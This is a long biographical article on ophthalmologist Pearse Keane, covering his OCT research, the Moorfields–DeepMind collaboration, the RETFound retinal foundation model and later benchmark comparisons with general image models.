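# Pearse Keane: his career from Irish medical training to leading medical AI at Moorfields and UCL

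## Medical training in Ireland and retinal imaging research in Los Angeles

Pearse Keane is an Irish eye doctor who specialises in diseases of the retina and in artificial intelligence (AI). According to Stanford University's *Pearse A. Keane*, he is Professor of Artificial Medical Intelligence at University College London (UCL), a consultant at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and director of INSIGHT, the hospital's health data research hub. He started Moorfields' collaboration with the AI company Google DeepMind, and his group later built RETFound, an openly released AI model for retinal images. In an interview with Jones (2025), *The human driving AI in ophthalmology*, he said that the system he and DeepMind had published in 2018 was still not in routine use.

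### The retina, its diseases and the tools for reading them

The retina is the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that turns light into signals for the brain. It is roughly a quarter of a millimetre thick and has several layers, with the light-sensing cells (photoreceptors) at the back. The retinal pigment epithelium, a single layer of supporting cells, lies behind the photoreceptors, and the choroid, a layer of blood vessels, lies behind the epithelium. People use the macula, the small central part of the retina, to read and recognise faces, so a little damage there can destroy more useful sight than a lot of damage at the edge.

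A colour fundus photograph is an ordinary photograph of the back of the eye. It shows bleeding, scars and the pattern of the vessels, but a doctor cannot use it to measure how deep a pool of fluid is. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) can measure depth. In an interview for the Irish Times article *Eye scan breakthrough stems from Irishman's ‘lightbulb moment’*, Keane compared OCT with ultrasound, which measures echoes of sound instead of reflections of light. Light returns too fast to time directly, so the scanner combines the returning beam with a reference beam and uses their interference to work out how deep each reflection arose. One sweep gives a cross-section in which the retina's layers appear as bands.

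Much of Keane's work concerns age-related macular degeneration (AMD) and diabetic retinopathy. AMD affects the central retina and is, he told the newspaper, the most common cause of irreversible blindness in Ireland and the UK. In its "wet" form, new blood vessels grow from the choroid under the retina, where they leak and bleed, and patients can lose their sight quickly. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's own blood vessels caused by diabetes. Doctors now treat wet AMD and some diabetic eye disease by injecting drugs that block VEGF, a protein that makes vessels grow and leak. The effect wears off, so patients need repeated injections, and doctors use OCT to judge when the next one is due. In The Ophthalmologist's *Pearse A. Keane* (2023), he called these injections the biggest breakthrough in his field and doubted that they would have been nearly as successful without OCT, which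 arrived at almost the same time.

His later AI work uses deep learning, in which a program with many layers of adjustable numbers learns to recognise patterns from examples, such as scans labelled by doctors, without a programmer writing the rules. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a large body of general data and then adapted to many specific tasks.

### Dublin, Baltimore and Cork

Keane comes from Dublin and studied medicine at University College Dublin. He traces his first interest in eye surgery to a Tom Clancy novel he read at about twelve, in which the hero's wife is an eye surgeon at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. As a medical student, he was drawn to ophthalmology because it relied on technology. Midway through the course, he read about a "bionic eye" that Mark Humayun was developing, also at Johns Hopkins. Keane wrote to Humayun in 1999, and The Irish Times reports that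 Humayun invited him to Baltimore to work on the project.

In some kinds of blindness, the photoreceptors die but many of the nerve cells in front of them survive. The device, a grid of electrodes on the retina, can stimulate those surviving cells directly, and the patient sees dots of light. MIT Technology Review's *Seeing is believing* describes a 1996 experiment in which Humayun and a colleague placed a five-by-five grid of electrodes in a volunteer's eye and tried to produce the letter "U". The dots had flickered in earlier tests, and the doctors had steadied them by sending the pulses faster. The volunteer was Harold Churchey. In the year of Keane's letter, a British newspaper reported the brief return of his sight (Curry, 1999, *I could see the letter H. It was amazing*). Humayun's work eventually led to the Argus II implant, which gave partial sight to hundreds of people with complete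 retinal blindness, according to Demetriou's *USC research coalition uses computer models to accelerate advancements in vision science*.

Exaly's *Pearse A Keane* (2024), a list of his papers, includes one on this subject, a 2007 article in the *Journal of Neural Engineering* on how well people get about with simulated prosthetic vision. The simulation uses a display to imitate the few coarse dots that an implant can provide. The article probably grew out of the Baltimore project, though it appeared eight years after the letter. The project had a larger effect on Keane's plans. He has said that from then on he wanted to combine patient care with research, as clinical academics do.

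His degrees, all from University College Dublin, reflect that aim. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Professor Pearse Keane* lists two for 2002: the MB BCh BAO, which is the standard Irish medical degree, and a Bachelor of Medical Science. He then earned a master's degree in physiology in 2004 and an MD in 2010. An Irish MD is a research doctorate that a qualified doctor earns with a thesis, unlike the American MD, which is the basic medical degree.

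The surgical and ophthalmic colleges run a separate series of professional examinations. In 2006 Keane became a member of the Royal College of Surgeons in Ireland (MRCSI) and of the Royal College of Ophthalmologists in the UK (MRCOphth). These memberships certify the knowledge and clinical skill expected of a doctor in the earlier years of specialist training, the first in surgery and the second in eye disease. In 2012 he obtained the fellowship of the Royal College of Ophthalmologists (FRCOphth), which comes near the end of specialist training. Trainees in the UK must pass its examinations to complete their training in ophthalmology.

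He began that training in Cork and Waterford, in the south of Ireland. In Cork he worked for Philip Cleary, an eye surgeon who had acquired an early OCT machine, and at Cork University Hospital he saw what the technique could do for research. He told Jones that OCT was then just becoming the dominant way to image the retina. He decided to go to the United States to study it.

### Measuring the retina by hand at Doheny

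From 2007 to 2009, Keane worked at the Doheny Eye Institute in Los Angeles alongside some of the inventors of OCT. He was based in its image reading centre, where trained graders measure scans under fixed rules so that results from different patients are comparable. His senior colleagues there included SriniVas Sadda, a retina specialist who directed Doheny's imaging unit, and Alexander Walsh, who worked on software for analysing the scans.

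Many clinics and drug trials of the time tracked wet AMD by a single measurement, the thickness of the central retina. Software in the widely used Stratus OCT scanner calculated it automatically by identifying the front and back surfaces of the retina and measuring the distance between them. In diseased eyes, the software often picked the wrong surfaces. Sadda reported in Retina Today in November 2007 that more than 90% of 200 consecutive cases had some boundary error and 33% had a moderate or severe one. The worst errors were often in eyes with new vessels under the retina, where the measurement mattered most. Even when the software worked as designed, it counted fluid under the retina as part of the retina's thickness.

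Doheny's answer was to have people draw the boundaries. This is segmentation, the marking of which tissue or fluid each part of a scan shows. The centre's engineers had written a program called OCTOR, which Keane, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2008), in *Quantitative Subanalysis of Optical Coherence Tomography after Treatment with Ranibizumab*, liken to a painting program joined to a calculator. A grader opened the six cross-sections of an eye, which passed through the centre of the macula like the spokes of a wheel, and traced the edges of each structure with a mouse. The lines enclosed up to four spaces:

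- the retina itself
- subretinal fluid, which collects between the retina and the pigment epithelium
- subretinal tissue, solid material in the same place
- pigment epithelial detachments, where the pigment epithelium has lifted away from what lies beneath it

The program counted the pixels between two lines, converted the count to micrometres and estimated the thickness in the gaps between the spokes. Volume is the average thickness multiplied by the area measured. The standard grid is a circle six millimetres across, with an area of about 28 square millimetres. Sadda gives a normal retinal volume of about 7 cubic millimetres, which corresponds to an average thickness of about 250 micrometres over that area.

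Keane was first author of the 2008 study, which used OCTOR to track changes inside the eye after treatment with ranibizumab, a VEGF-blocking drug that the US regulator had approved in June 2006. The team reviewed the records of all 140 patients who had a first injection at Doheny between July 2006 and September 2007. They included 95 and excluded the rest, mostly because they lacked suitable scans or had already received the drug elsewhere. The average age was 81. The graders did not know the patients' clinical details. The table gives the average change in volume from before treatment, in cubic millimetres.

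| | Month 1 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with scans | 80 | 84 | 58 | 37 |
| Retina | −0.43 | −0.33 | −0.28 | −0.32 |
| Subretinal fluid | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| Subretinal tissue | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Pigment epithelial detachment | −0.30 | −0.18 | −0.35 | −0.45 |

The swelling of the retina went down fast and then partly came back. The detachments shrank more slowly, and had shrunk most at nine months. Average visual acuity followed the retina more than the detachments: it improved from 20/129 before treatment to 20/112 at one month and was back at 20/126 by the ninth. (At 20/129, a person must stand 20 feet away to read what a normal eye reads at 129.)

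Keane and his co-authors suggested that the drug might become less effective with repeated use, an effect called tachyphylaxis. They also proposed long-term degeneration of the retina and the timing of the injections as possible explanations. The abstract mentions only tachyphylaxis, but the timing deserves weight too. Doctors gave injections when they saw a need rather than on a fixed schedule, and the average time since the last injection grew from 47 days at month three to 84 days at month nine. An eye that has gone twelve weeks without the drug may swell again for that reason alone. The number of patients also fell by more than half between months one and nine, and those still coming for scans may have been the harder cases. The study was retrospective and had no control group, so it cannot separate these possibilities.

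The study is stronger as a demonstration of the method. One month after the first injection, the scanner's own software showed that the centre of the retina had thinned by 73 micrometres, while the hand-drawn lines showed 45. Much of the difference is presumably fluid that the software had counted as retina and that had since drained from under it. Sadda described a similar benefit from a comparison of three VEGF-blocking drugs, in which detachments grew in 18 patients on pegaptanib and shrank in 35 on bevacizumab. The automatic measurements showed such differences only faintly or missed them. The groups differed a good deal before treatment, so the comparison is weak evidence about which drug is better, but it does show that a single thickness figure can hide changes under the retina.

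In a second 2008 paper, published in *Ophthalmology*, Keane examined how OCT measurements, including these volumes, relate to visual acuity in wet AMD. AMD Book's *Prognostic Factors in OCT* reports that poor acuity was associated mainly with a larger volume of subretinal tissue and, less often, with a thicker retina. The volumes of subretinal fluid and of the detachments had no significant association with acuity. Even the measurements that did left much of the difference in acuity unexplained, since patients with similar volumes could have very different acuity. Keane's group attributed this to the complexity of the disease and the limits of the scanners. The finding is awkward for clinics because fluid is the most conspicuous feature on the scan and the one that treatment most visibly removes.

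Further papers from 2009 and 2010 in Exaly's list extend this kind of measurement to cysts within the retina, to reading ability and to swelling of the macula in diabetes. Segmenting six cross-sections per eye by hand was manageable, but the next generation of scanners, known as spectral-domain OCT, would produce far more. Sadda had already warned in 2007 that grading such data by hand would be impractical. Walsh was developing a program, OCTANE, to automate the drawing, though it still needed testing in clinical trials. Keane thus learned to read OCT in a group that knew what it wanted to automate but did not yet have a program that could do it reliably. The system he later built with DeepMind used deep learning to perform segmentation as its first stage.

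### Why he left for London

Keane could do research in Los Angeles, but it gave him no route to the career he wanted. To practise a specialty in the United States, a doctor normally has to complete a residency there, which is several years of supervised hospital training. Specialist training in another country generally does not replace it. Keane told Jones that an academic career in America would have meant getting into an ophthalmology residency, which is very difficult for a foreign graduate. The Doheny Eye Institute's research fellowships do not solve that problem, and its *Education* page describes fellows who return to their home institutions afterwards.

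Keane was deciding between Ireland and the United States when, at the 2008 meeting of the Association for Research in Vision and Ophthalmology in Florida, he ran into Tom Flynn, an Irish ophthalmologist who was working at Moorfields and doing a PhD at UCL. Flynn told him about a new kind of British training post. Keane recalled in The Ophthalmologist's *Pearse Keane* (2020) that a recently formed public body, the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), would fund a job at Moorfields that was half clinical work and half research. He could finish his specialist training in the same post. He has called meeting Flynn the most serendipitous moment of his career, though the offer also fitted a plan he had held since the letter to Humayun.

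Keane moved to Moorfields in 2010 as an NIHR Clinical Lecturer. His years of tracing retinal layers and fluid also helped him in the clinic, where more senior colleagues asked him to interpret their scans.

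## Posts, fellowships and honours at Moorfields and UCL

Keane's clinical lectureship was temporary. To stay in research afterwards, he needed a senior job at the hospital and a funder who would pay for his time away from patients, and he got both at about the same time.

Keane probably became a consultant, the senior grade of hospital doctor in the UK, in 2015. When Moorfields announced a large NIHR award to him, by the middle of that year, it called him a "Moorfields doctor" and named other people as the consultants who would support his studies. He was using the title of consultant by January 2016, when The Ophthalmologist published Keane and Walsh's *The Eye Exam's Quantum Leap*. He became a professor at UCL between 2020 and 2023. Response-ability, which ran a technology conference in 2020, introduced him that year as an NIHR clinician scientist at UCL. *New NIHR Senior Investigators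 2023*, a notice from the NIHR's research centre at Moorfields, gives his title as Professor of Artificial Medical Intelligence.

Moorfields Eye Hospital's staff page lists Keane as an "Honorary Consultant Ophthalmologist". British universities usually employ senior clinical academics, and the hospital gives them an honorary contract so that they can treat its patients. These doctors run clinics and carry responsibility as other consultants do. The staff page puts the title next to his UCL professorship, which fits this arrangement. The hospital's *Professor Pearse Keane awarded The Royal Society's Gabor Medal 2025* omits the word "honorary".

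### The Clinician Scientist award and binocular OCT

Keane received an NIHR Clinician Scientist award of just under £1 million over five years. He was the first ophthalmologist in the UK to receive one, according to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Doctor on a mission to reinvent eye examination wins prestigious award*. The award funded research on binocular OCT, a scanner that patients would operate themselves. The idea came from Alexander Walsh, his former mentor at Doheny, who had founded a Los Angeles company, Envision Diagnostics, to develop it. Keane was to test whether each of the scanner's tests was accurate and gave consistent results.

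An ordinary OCT scanner needs an operator to line it up and scan each eye in turn. Keane and Walsh thought this was one reason eye clinics were so slow. A patient on anti-VEGF injections might come in every four to six weeks, potentially for years, and commonly waited two to three hours for a simple appointment. Much of that time was spent in separate queues for the receptionist, the nurse who tested vision, the scan and the doctor, who sometimes sent the patient back for a better scan. Moorfields staff performed more than 2,500 OCT scans in the last week of April 2015, and Keane and Walsh expected the number to keep rising. They wanted one machine to do all the preliminary tests in a single sitting.

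Reena Chopra, an optometrist at Moorfields, worked on the machine for her PhD at UCL. It has an eyepiece for each eye. In *The Young Researcher's View*, Chopra (2020) explains that the eyepieces line themselves up with the patient's eyes, so nobody has to move the device. A loudspeaker gives the patient instructions, and a screen inside the device shows letters of different sizes. The patient reads them aloud, and voice-recognition software checks the answers.

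Binocular OCT also uses a different laser, a "swept-source" laser, which runs rapidly through a range of wavelengths. One common scanner of the time could image to a depth of 1.9 millimetres, enough for the retina but far too little for a whole eye, which is typically 20 to 25 millimetres long. Keane and Walsh gave a depth of 40 to 60 millimetres for the newest swept-source lasers. With adjustable optics, a single device could scan everything from the front of the eye to the retina. Because it scans both eyes at once, it can also compare them, which doctors need to do when they examine the pupils or measure a squint.

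Moorfields had expected a prototype of the binocular OCT system by the middle of 2015. The team assembled it in May 2016, according to the Health Research Authority's *Automated, quantitative pupil assessment using binocular OCT*, and then needed to find out whether elderly people with poor sight could use it. Chopra, Mulholland and colleagues (2017), in *Human Factor and Usability Testing of a Binocular Optical Coherence Tomography System*, tested it on 45 people with chronic eye disease, whose average age was 63, and 15 people without. None had used it before, and all 60 completed the full set of tests without assistance. The median time was 702 seconds for the patients and 637 seconds for the others. About four in five people in each group found the prototype easier to use than common technologies such as smartphones.

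That is a good result for a first attempt, but Chopra reports that a small proportion of the vision tests produced data the team could not grade, because the voice recognition was not sensitive enough. The team also timed only the examination, not the hospital visit, so the study could not show whether the machine would shorten waiting times.

The pupil study was a harder test because the team could compare the prototype with an existing instrument. When light falls on one healthy eye, both pupils constrict. If disease has damaged the retina or optic nerve of one eye, light on that eye makes both pupils constrict less than light on the other. Doctors call this a relative afferent pupillary defect and usually look for it by swinging a torch from eye to eye. The prototype flashes a light into each eye in turn while taking rapid OCT images of both irises. Software measures pupil width in each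 pair of images, works out how far the pupils constricted after each flash and takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. The researchers counted a result beyond 0.5 log units in either direction as abnormal.

Chopra and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Pupillometry Using a Prototype Binocular Optical Coherence Tomography System*, examined 50 people with a confirmed defect and 50 healthy people. Everyone took the test twice on the prototype and once on the RAPDx, a commercial device that measures pupils with infrared light. The prototype measured pupil size very consistently from one test to the next (correlation above 0.90), but it was less good at finding the defect.

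| | Binocular OCT | RAPDx |
|---|---|---|
| Defects detected, out of 50 | 37 (74%) | 41 (82%) |
| Healthy people correctly cleared, out of 50 | 43 (86%) | 47 (94%) |
| Overall accuracy (95% confidence interval) | 80% (71–87%) | 88% (80–94%) |

The researchers thought that eye movements during the scan were a likely cause. The gap between the devices is not large for a study of this size. The false alarms are a bigger worry because the machine is meant to examine every patient. Half of the people in the study had the defect, but the share would be much lower in most clinics. If it were 5%, then among 1,000 patients the prototype would find 37 of the 50 with the defect and wrongly flag 133 of the 950 without it. Nearly four in five of its warnings would be false, so a doctor would still need the torch.

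Chopra also describes a study of squint in which the device correctly identified the direction of both horizontal and vertical deviations. The award's first targets were AMD and diabetic retinopathy, but she reports no test of how well the device detects or monitors either disease. Keane and Walsh had hoped to gain a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, by 2018, but Chopra still called the device a prototype in late 2020. She listed further testing and an economic study as the next steps. Five years earlier, in ESCRS's *Ocular Imaging*, Keane had spoken of doing such a study.

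The project produced a machine that patients could use, but its accuracy was mixed and it was far from replacing the eye examination. The award may have mattered more for the research time it gave Keane. He began working with DeepMind in 2015, and Chopra interned there during her PhD before joining Google Health as a clinician scientist. The two projects also complement each other, because a scanner that needs no operator is much more useful if software can read the scans.

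### Later grants

Keane's next long award was a Future Leaders Fellowship from UKRI, the British government's main research funder, which he has held since 2020, according to Health Data Research UK. UKRI describes the scheme as support for early-career researchers for up to seven years. Keane had qualified in medicine 18 years earlier, but clinical academics train as doctors first and often start their own research groups late. Fellows in a round announced in October 2020 received between £400,000 and £1.5 million each, according to Newcastle University (2020), which suggests the likely size of Keane's award. His group published RETFound, the retinal foundation model, while he held the fellowship.

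UKRI also gave him £453,000 for a project on foundation models for eye imaging and the diagnosis of retinal disease. Optician's *UK announces AI eye care research funding* lists the award as part of a £13 million package for AI in health. The money was for this specific project, rather than for supporting him over many years as a fellowship would.

In 2023 the NIHR made him a Senior Investigator, a title for established leaders of health research. The title mainly recognises standing, whereas his Clinician Scientist award had funded a particular programme. Alastair Denniston, a Birmingham ophthalmologist who studies how to evaluate and regulate medical AI, received the title the same year. Keane also co-leads the imaging and digital innovation theme at the NIHR Moorfields Biomedical Research Centre, a partnership between the hospital and UCL that tries to turn laboratory findings into treatments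 and tests.

The Alcon Research Institute, part of the eye-care company Alcon, later gave him a $250,000 Senior Investigator Grant, which is unrelated to the NIHR title despite the similar name. The grant followed the publication of RETFound in September 2023 and was for a successor, RETFound-L, that would combine image analysis with a large language model, which works with text. NIHR Moorfields Biomedical Research Centre's *Grant award will fund next-gen medical AI model in ophthalmology* sets out a plan to make RETFound-L free for other researchers to use in non-commercial work. When Keane described his past year for The Ophthalmologist's 2026 Power List, he discussed Global RETFound, a much larger project based on colour fundus photographs from more than 65 countries, but did not mention RETFound-L.

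### INSIGHT

Both the research and the grants depend on access to a great many eye images. INSIGHT, the Moorfields data hub, holds more than 35 million of them, linked to clinical records, according to NIHR Moorfields Biomedical Research Centre's *Prof Pearse Keane awarded Royal Society's Gabor Medal*. The linked records make the collection valuable because a scan alone shows only the state of an eye on one day. Researchers can use the records to find out which patients later lost sight or fell ill, and can train a program to look for early signs.

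Other descriptions of the hub give the number as "over 30 million". This is consistent with 35 million and is probably an older figure, since the hospital scans more patients every week. Both figures are for images, not people. At the 2015 rate of 2,500 OCT scans a week, Moorfields would need about 270 years to perform 35 million. A single visit must therefore produce many images, presumably because one OCT scan contains many cross-sections and staff often take photographs as well.

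The images are not public. Researchers need approval to use a dataset, and the hub then helps them with data preparation and computing for AI. It also involves patients in its work. By contrast, Keane's group openly released RETFound, a model it trained mostly on Moorfields images. Other hospitals can adapt the model to their own patients without receiving the images it was trained on.

The research centre credits Keane with leading the hub's creation and traces it to his collaboration with DeepMind. He was the hub's director by the time of the Alcon grant and still held the post in 2026. He and his colleague Siegfried Wagner have begun to link the hub's work to genetic data from the NIHR BioResource and UK Biobank, two large British collections of samples and health information from volunteers. They are also looking at links with scans of other parts of the body. They are interested in oculomics,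 the use of eye images to detect or predict disease elsewhere in the body.

### Honours

Keane's two most important honours both came in 2025. On 27 August the Royal Society named him that year's winner of the Gabor Medal, which is awarded for work that joins the life sciences with other disciplines and is named after Dennis Gabor, the engineer who invented holography. The winner receives a silver-gilt medal and £2,000, according to the Royal Society's *Gabor Medal*. The Royal Society (2025) chose Keane for "pioneering, developing and facilitating retinal image analysis using artificial intelligence" to diagnose disorders of the eye and of the rest of the body. "Facilitating" is an unusual word in a scientific citation, but it suits Keane, who has spent much of his career arranging data and partnerships so that other people could build things. His closest predecessor is probably Alison Noble,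 who won in 2019 for extracting clinical information from ultrasound scans.

In 2025, existing members of the US National Academy of Medicine elected Keane as one of 10 new international members, alongside 90 regular ones. The academy announced the results on 20 October (Indiana University School of Medicine, *Infectious disease physician-scientist elected to National Academy of Medicine*, 2025). It has more than 2,500 members, of whom a little over 200 are international. Keane was elected for starting the DeepMind collaboration, fostering the first foundation model in ophthalmology and helping to create the field of oculomics. Members agree to volunteer for the US National Academies, which advise the country on science and medicine.

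The Evening Standard included Keane in its list of influential Londoners in 2019, and The Economist profiled him in 2020. The Ophthalmologist put him in the top ten of its Power List in 2022 and again in 2026, when he said he could not discuss his influence on the field without mentioning his research team.

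## The AI studies he led and what they found

### The agreement with DeepMind

In July 2015 Keane read in Wired UK about DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought the year before. Its researchers had recently published an AI system that learned to play more than 40 Atari video games. Keane thought similar methods could read OCT scans, so he wrote to Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, on LinkedIn. Suleyman answered quickly, and in July 2016 Moorfields and DeepMind signed a formal agreement covering about one million anonymised scans.

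The agreement raised concern because a public hospital was giving patients' data to DeepMind, a company owned by Google. Under a separate arrangement, another London hospital trust, the Royal Free, had already given DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients for a clinical app. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the Royal Free had broken data protection law.

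The Moorfields project was research on anonymised images, and De Fauw, Keane and colleagues published its rules in *Automated analysis of retinal imaging using machine learning techniques for computer vision* (2017). The project included everyone who had digital retinal images from Moorfields between January 2007 and January 2017, except patients who had already told the hospital not to share their data. Nobody asked the others for consent, which the Information Commissioner's guidance does not generally require for anonymised data. Moorfields staff removed identifying details before any data left the hospital. Their existing software could miss some of these details in a small number of cases, so DeepMind helped the hospital's IT team write a second program. DeepMind kept the data encrypted in a London data centre and had to destroy it when the five-year agreement expired.

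These rules do more to protect privacy than to settle who should oversee the work or profit from it. The "external" monitor was the information governance team at Moorfields, one of the two partners. DeepMind could keep the algorithms after destroying the scans. A patient satisfied with the anonymisation could still object to a company building a product from NHS records, and DeepMind's health team moved into Google itself in 2019.

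### The 2018 system

The first results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2018. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of two deep-learning networks that work in sequence. Keane and DeepMind's Olaf Ronneberger were the paper's joint senior authors.

The first network turns a raw OCT scan, made up of 128 cross-sections, into a three-dimensional tissue map. It assigns every point in the scan to one of 15 classes, such as a layer of the retina, a pool of fluid or a flaw in the image. Keane had done this labelling by hand at Doheny, with some of the same classes, including subretinal fluid and pigment epithelial detachments. To train the network, human graders segmented parts of 877 scans, usually about three cross-sections in each, which took roughly as much work as segmenting 21 scans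 in full.

The second network uses only the tissue map. It estimates the probability of each of several diseases and recommends one of four levels of referral: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only. The team trained it on 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients, each scan labelled with a confirmed diagnosis and the correct referral. That is a small fraction of the million examinations in the protocol, presumably because someone had to establish the diagnosis and referral for every scan.

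Some regions of a scan are ambiguous even to specialists, so the team trained five copies of each network and combined their outputs. The five tissue maps differ only where the image is unclear, and a doctor can look through the alternatives.

For the main test, the team chose 997 other patients and used their later medical records to decide which referral each should have received. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same cases. The system made 55 errors, a rate of 5.5%. Working from the OCT scan alone, the two best specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, which were not significantly different from the system's. The other six experts did significantly worse. When the experts also had a fundus photograph and the patient's notes, as they normally would in a clinic, five of the eight did about as well as the system, which still had only the scan. The system never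 recommended observation only for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

The team also trained a single network to go directly from raw scan to referral. Its error rate was also 5.5%, so dividing the work between two networks did not make the system more accurate. It did make the system easier to adapt to a different scanner.

The team also tested the system on scans from a second manufacturer's machine. The segmentation network mislabelled the unfamiliar-looking tissue as extra layers of retina, and the system gave the wrong referral in 46.6% of cases. Graders then segmented parts of 152 scans from the new machine, and the team retrained the first network on the old and new examples together. They did not retrain the second network, because a pool of fluid looks the same on a tissue map whichever scanner recorded it. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or four of 116 patients. With so few patients,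 the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. A single network would probably have needed new scans with confirmed diagnoses, which are much harder to collect. It would also have given doctors no tissue map to check.

The test was retrospective. Doctors had already treated these patients, so the results cannot show whether doctors would follow the system's advice, or whether patients would receive their injections sooner or keep more of their sight. The test set also contained nearly equal numbers of patients at the four referral levels, so the error rate could differ in a clinic with another mix. De Fauw and colleagues named a randomised trial as the next step. Keane called the work a proof of concept and said that trials at several centres were in preparation.

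### Predicting disease

Keane and DeepMind next tried to predict wet AMD before it appeared. People with the disease in one eye are at high risk of developing it in the other, and early treatment can save sight. In 2020, Yim, Chopra, Keane and colleagues described in Nature Medicine a system that used OCT scans and tissue maps to predict whether the second eye would develop wet AMD within six months.

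They reported results at two settings. At the first, the system flagged 80% of the scans from eyes that went on to develop the disease (its sensitivity), but it also flagged 45% of the other scans, a specificity of 55%. The stricter setting raised specificity to 90% but cut sensitivity to 34%. The first setting might be good enough for deciding who should have extra check-ups, which do little harm. A doctor considering preventive injections into a healthy eye would want fewer false alarms, but the stricter setting missed about two thirds of the scans from eyes that later developed the disease.

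For their work in oculomics, Keane and Siegfried Wagner built AlzEye, which links the eye records of 353,157 Moorfields patients to national data on hospital admissions. In a 2023 paper in Neurology, Wagner, Keane and colleagues found that a layer of nerve cells in the inner retina was on average about two micrometres thinner in people with Parkinson's disease. They found a similar association in UK Biobank, where scans were taken about seven years before diagnosis on average, though only 53 participants developed the disease. The finding suggests that Parkinson's affects the retina early. The difference is too small to diagnose the disease, because it is less than 1% of the retina's thickness and healthy people vary by more than that.

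### How RETFound learns

The 2018 system could learn only from scans with a confirmed diagnosis, but Moorfields had far more images without one. RETFound, which Yukun Zhou, Keane and colleagues published in Nature in 2023, was a way to use those images. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Quest to build the first medical AI foundation model* reports that RETFound was trained on 1.6 million retinal images curated by INSIGHT.

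RETFound was trained to reconstruct hidden patches of an image from the parts left visible. The original image supplied the right answer, so no doctor had to label anything. To continue a blood vessel across a gap, the model has to learn how vessels usually run and branch, which can later help it recognise disease. It was trained first on 1.3 million ordinary photographs and then on the retinal images, according to *UOPSL* (2025). *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes two RETFound models, one for OCT and one for colour fundus photographs. The fundus model learned from 904,170 photographs, according to *Evaluation of Clinically Steerable Retinal Image Generation from Foundation Model Latent Spaces* (2026).

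At this point RETFound can reconstruct images but cannot diagnose anything. Researchers who want to detect glaucoma, for example, add a small output layer and train the model further on photographs that doctors have labelled as showing glaucoma or not. This second step is called fine-tuning. Because RETFound has already learned general features of retinal images, it should need fewer labelled examples than a model trained from scratch.

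*The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* reports that in the 2023 tests, RETFound beat conventional models at several tasks in detecting eye disease and predicting disease elsewhere in the body, and that it depended less on expert labels. General image models have since become much stronger, and the later tests examine whether a model still benefits from special training on retinal images.

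### Tests against newer models

Keane's own group ran one of these tests. *Generalist versus Specialist Vision Foundation Models for Ocular Disease and Oculomics* (Zhou, Nderitu and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of RETFound with DINOv2 and DINOv3, general models trained on about 142 million and 1.7 billion ordinary images respectively. The newer version of RETFound, RETFound-DINOv2, was built by further training DINOv2 on the same roughly 904,000 retinal photographs used for the original.

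The comparison covered six tasks in detecting eye diseases and four in predicting heart attack, stroke, heart failure and Parkinson's disease. The scores below are AUROCs, where an AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random person with the disease than to a random person without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column shows how well models fine-tuned on AlzEye data predicted the four non-eye diseases in UK Biobank, which had different participants and cameras.

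| | Ten tasks, all training data | Ten tasks, 10% of training data | Diseases of the body, UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (largest version) | 0.800 | 0.705 | 0.560 |
| DINOv3 (large version) | 0.816 | 0.728 | 0.549 |
| Original RETFound | 0.809 | 0.701 | 0.571 |
| RETFound-DINOv2 | 0.830 | 0.720 | 0.599 |

Zhou and colleagues concluded that specialised models remain the best choice for clinical use, but the table supports a weaker claim. RETFound-DINOv2 came first with all the training data, but by only 0.014, and DINOv3 was slightly ahead when labelled examples were scarce, which is where a specialised model ought to help most. The original RETFound scored lower than DINOv3 in both columns. Both versions of RETFound had also been trained on AlzEye photographs, which may have helped them in the four tasks that used AlzEye data.

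The last column matters more for oculomics. Even the best model averaged 0.599 in UK Biobank, which is not far above chance and too low for a doctor to tell a patient anything useful about a future stroke.

In *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025), Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, a Swiss group, tested whether RETFound is worth its size. They fine-tuned RETFound, which has 303 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and general models with as few as 23 million. On OCT scans with eight possible diagnoses, the best small model was right 97.96% of the time and RETFound 97.29%. For swelling of the macula in diabetes, the figures were 99.24% and 99.06%. A hospital with modest computers would lose no accuracy by using the small models for these tasks.

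Isztl and colleagues found one exception. RETFound-DINOv2 came first in sorting diabetic retinopathy into five grades of severity, with an accuracy of 71.15%. Neighbouring grades can look very similar, and the dataset had far more images of some grades than of others. It makes sense that training on retinal images would help most under these conditions.

The least favourable result comes from a benchmark of ten public sets of fundus photographs. Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, found that general image models averaged an AUROC of 0.828 and eye-specific ones 0.667. The gap is partly an artefact, because two of the seven eye-specific entries were versions of RETFound-DINOv2 that scored exactly 0.50 on every dataset. Restrepo and colleagues froze all the models and trained only a simple classifier on their outputs. Zhou and colleagues used much the same method with RETFound-DINOv2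 and averaged 0.787, so the 0.50 scores are most likely due to a technical fault. Another of the seven was the OCT version of RETFound, which was never meant for fundus photographs.

Leaving out the two failed entries raises the eye-specific models' average to about 0.73, still well below that of the general models. The original fundus version of RETFound averaged about 0.71 across the ten datasets, against 0.82 for DINOv3. However, VisionFM, an eye-specific model from another group, averaged about 0.87. Evidently, eye-specific training can still help, even if RETFound's version of it is outdated.

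RETFound did particularly badly on one Brazilian set of photographs taken with a mobile device, scoring 0.55 to DINOv3's 0.80. Freezing the models may have put RETFound at a disadvantage, since its makers intended it for fine-tuning. But it has also performed poorly on unfamiliar data after fine-tuning. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) compares RETFound with a vote among three conventional networks. On one outside dataset, RETFound was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 68.4% for the vote.

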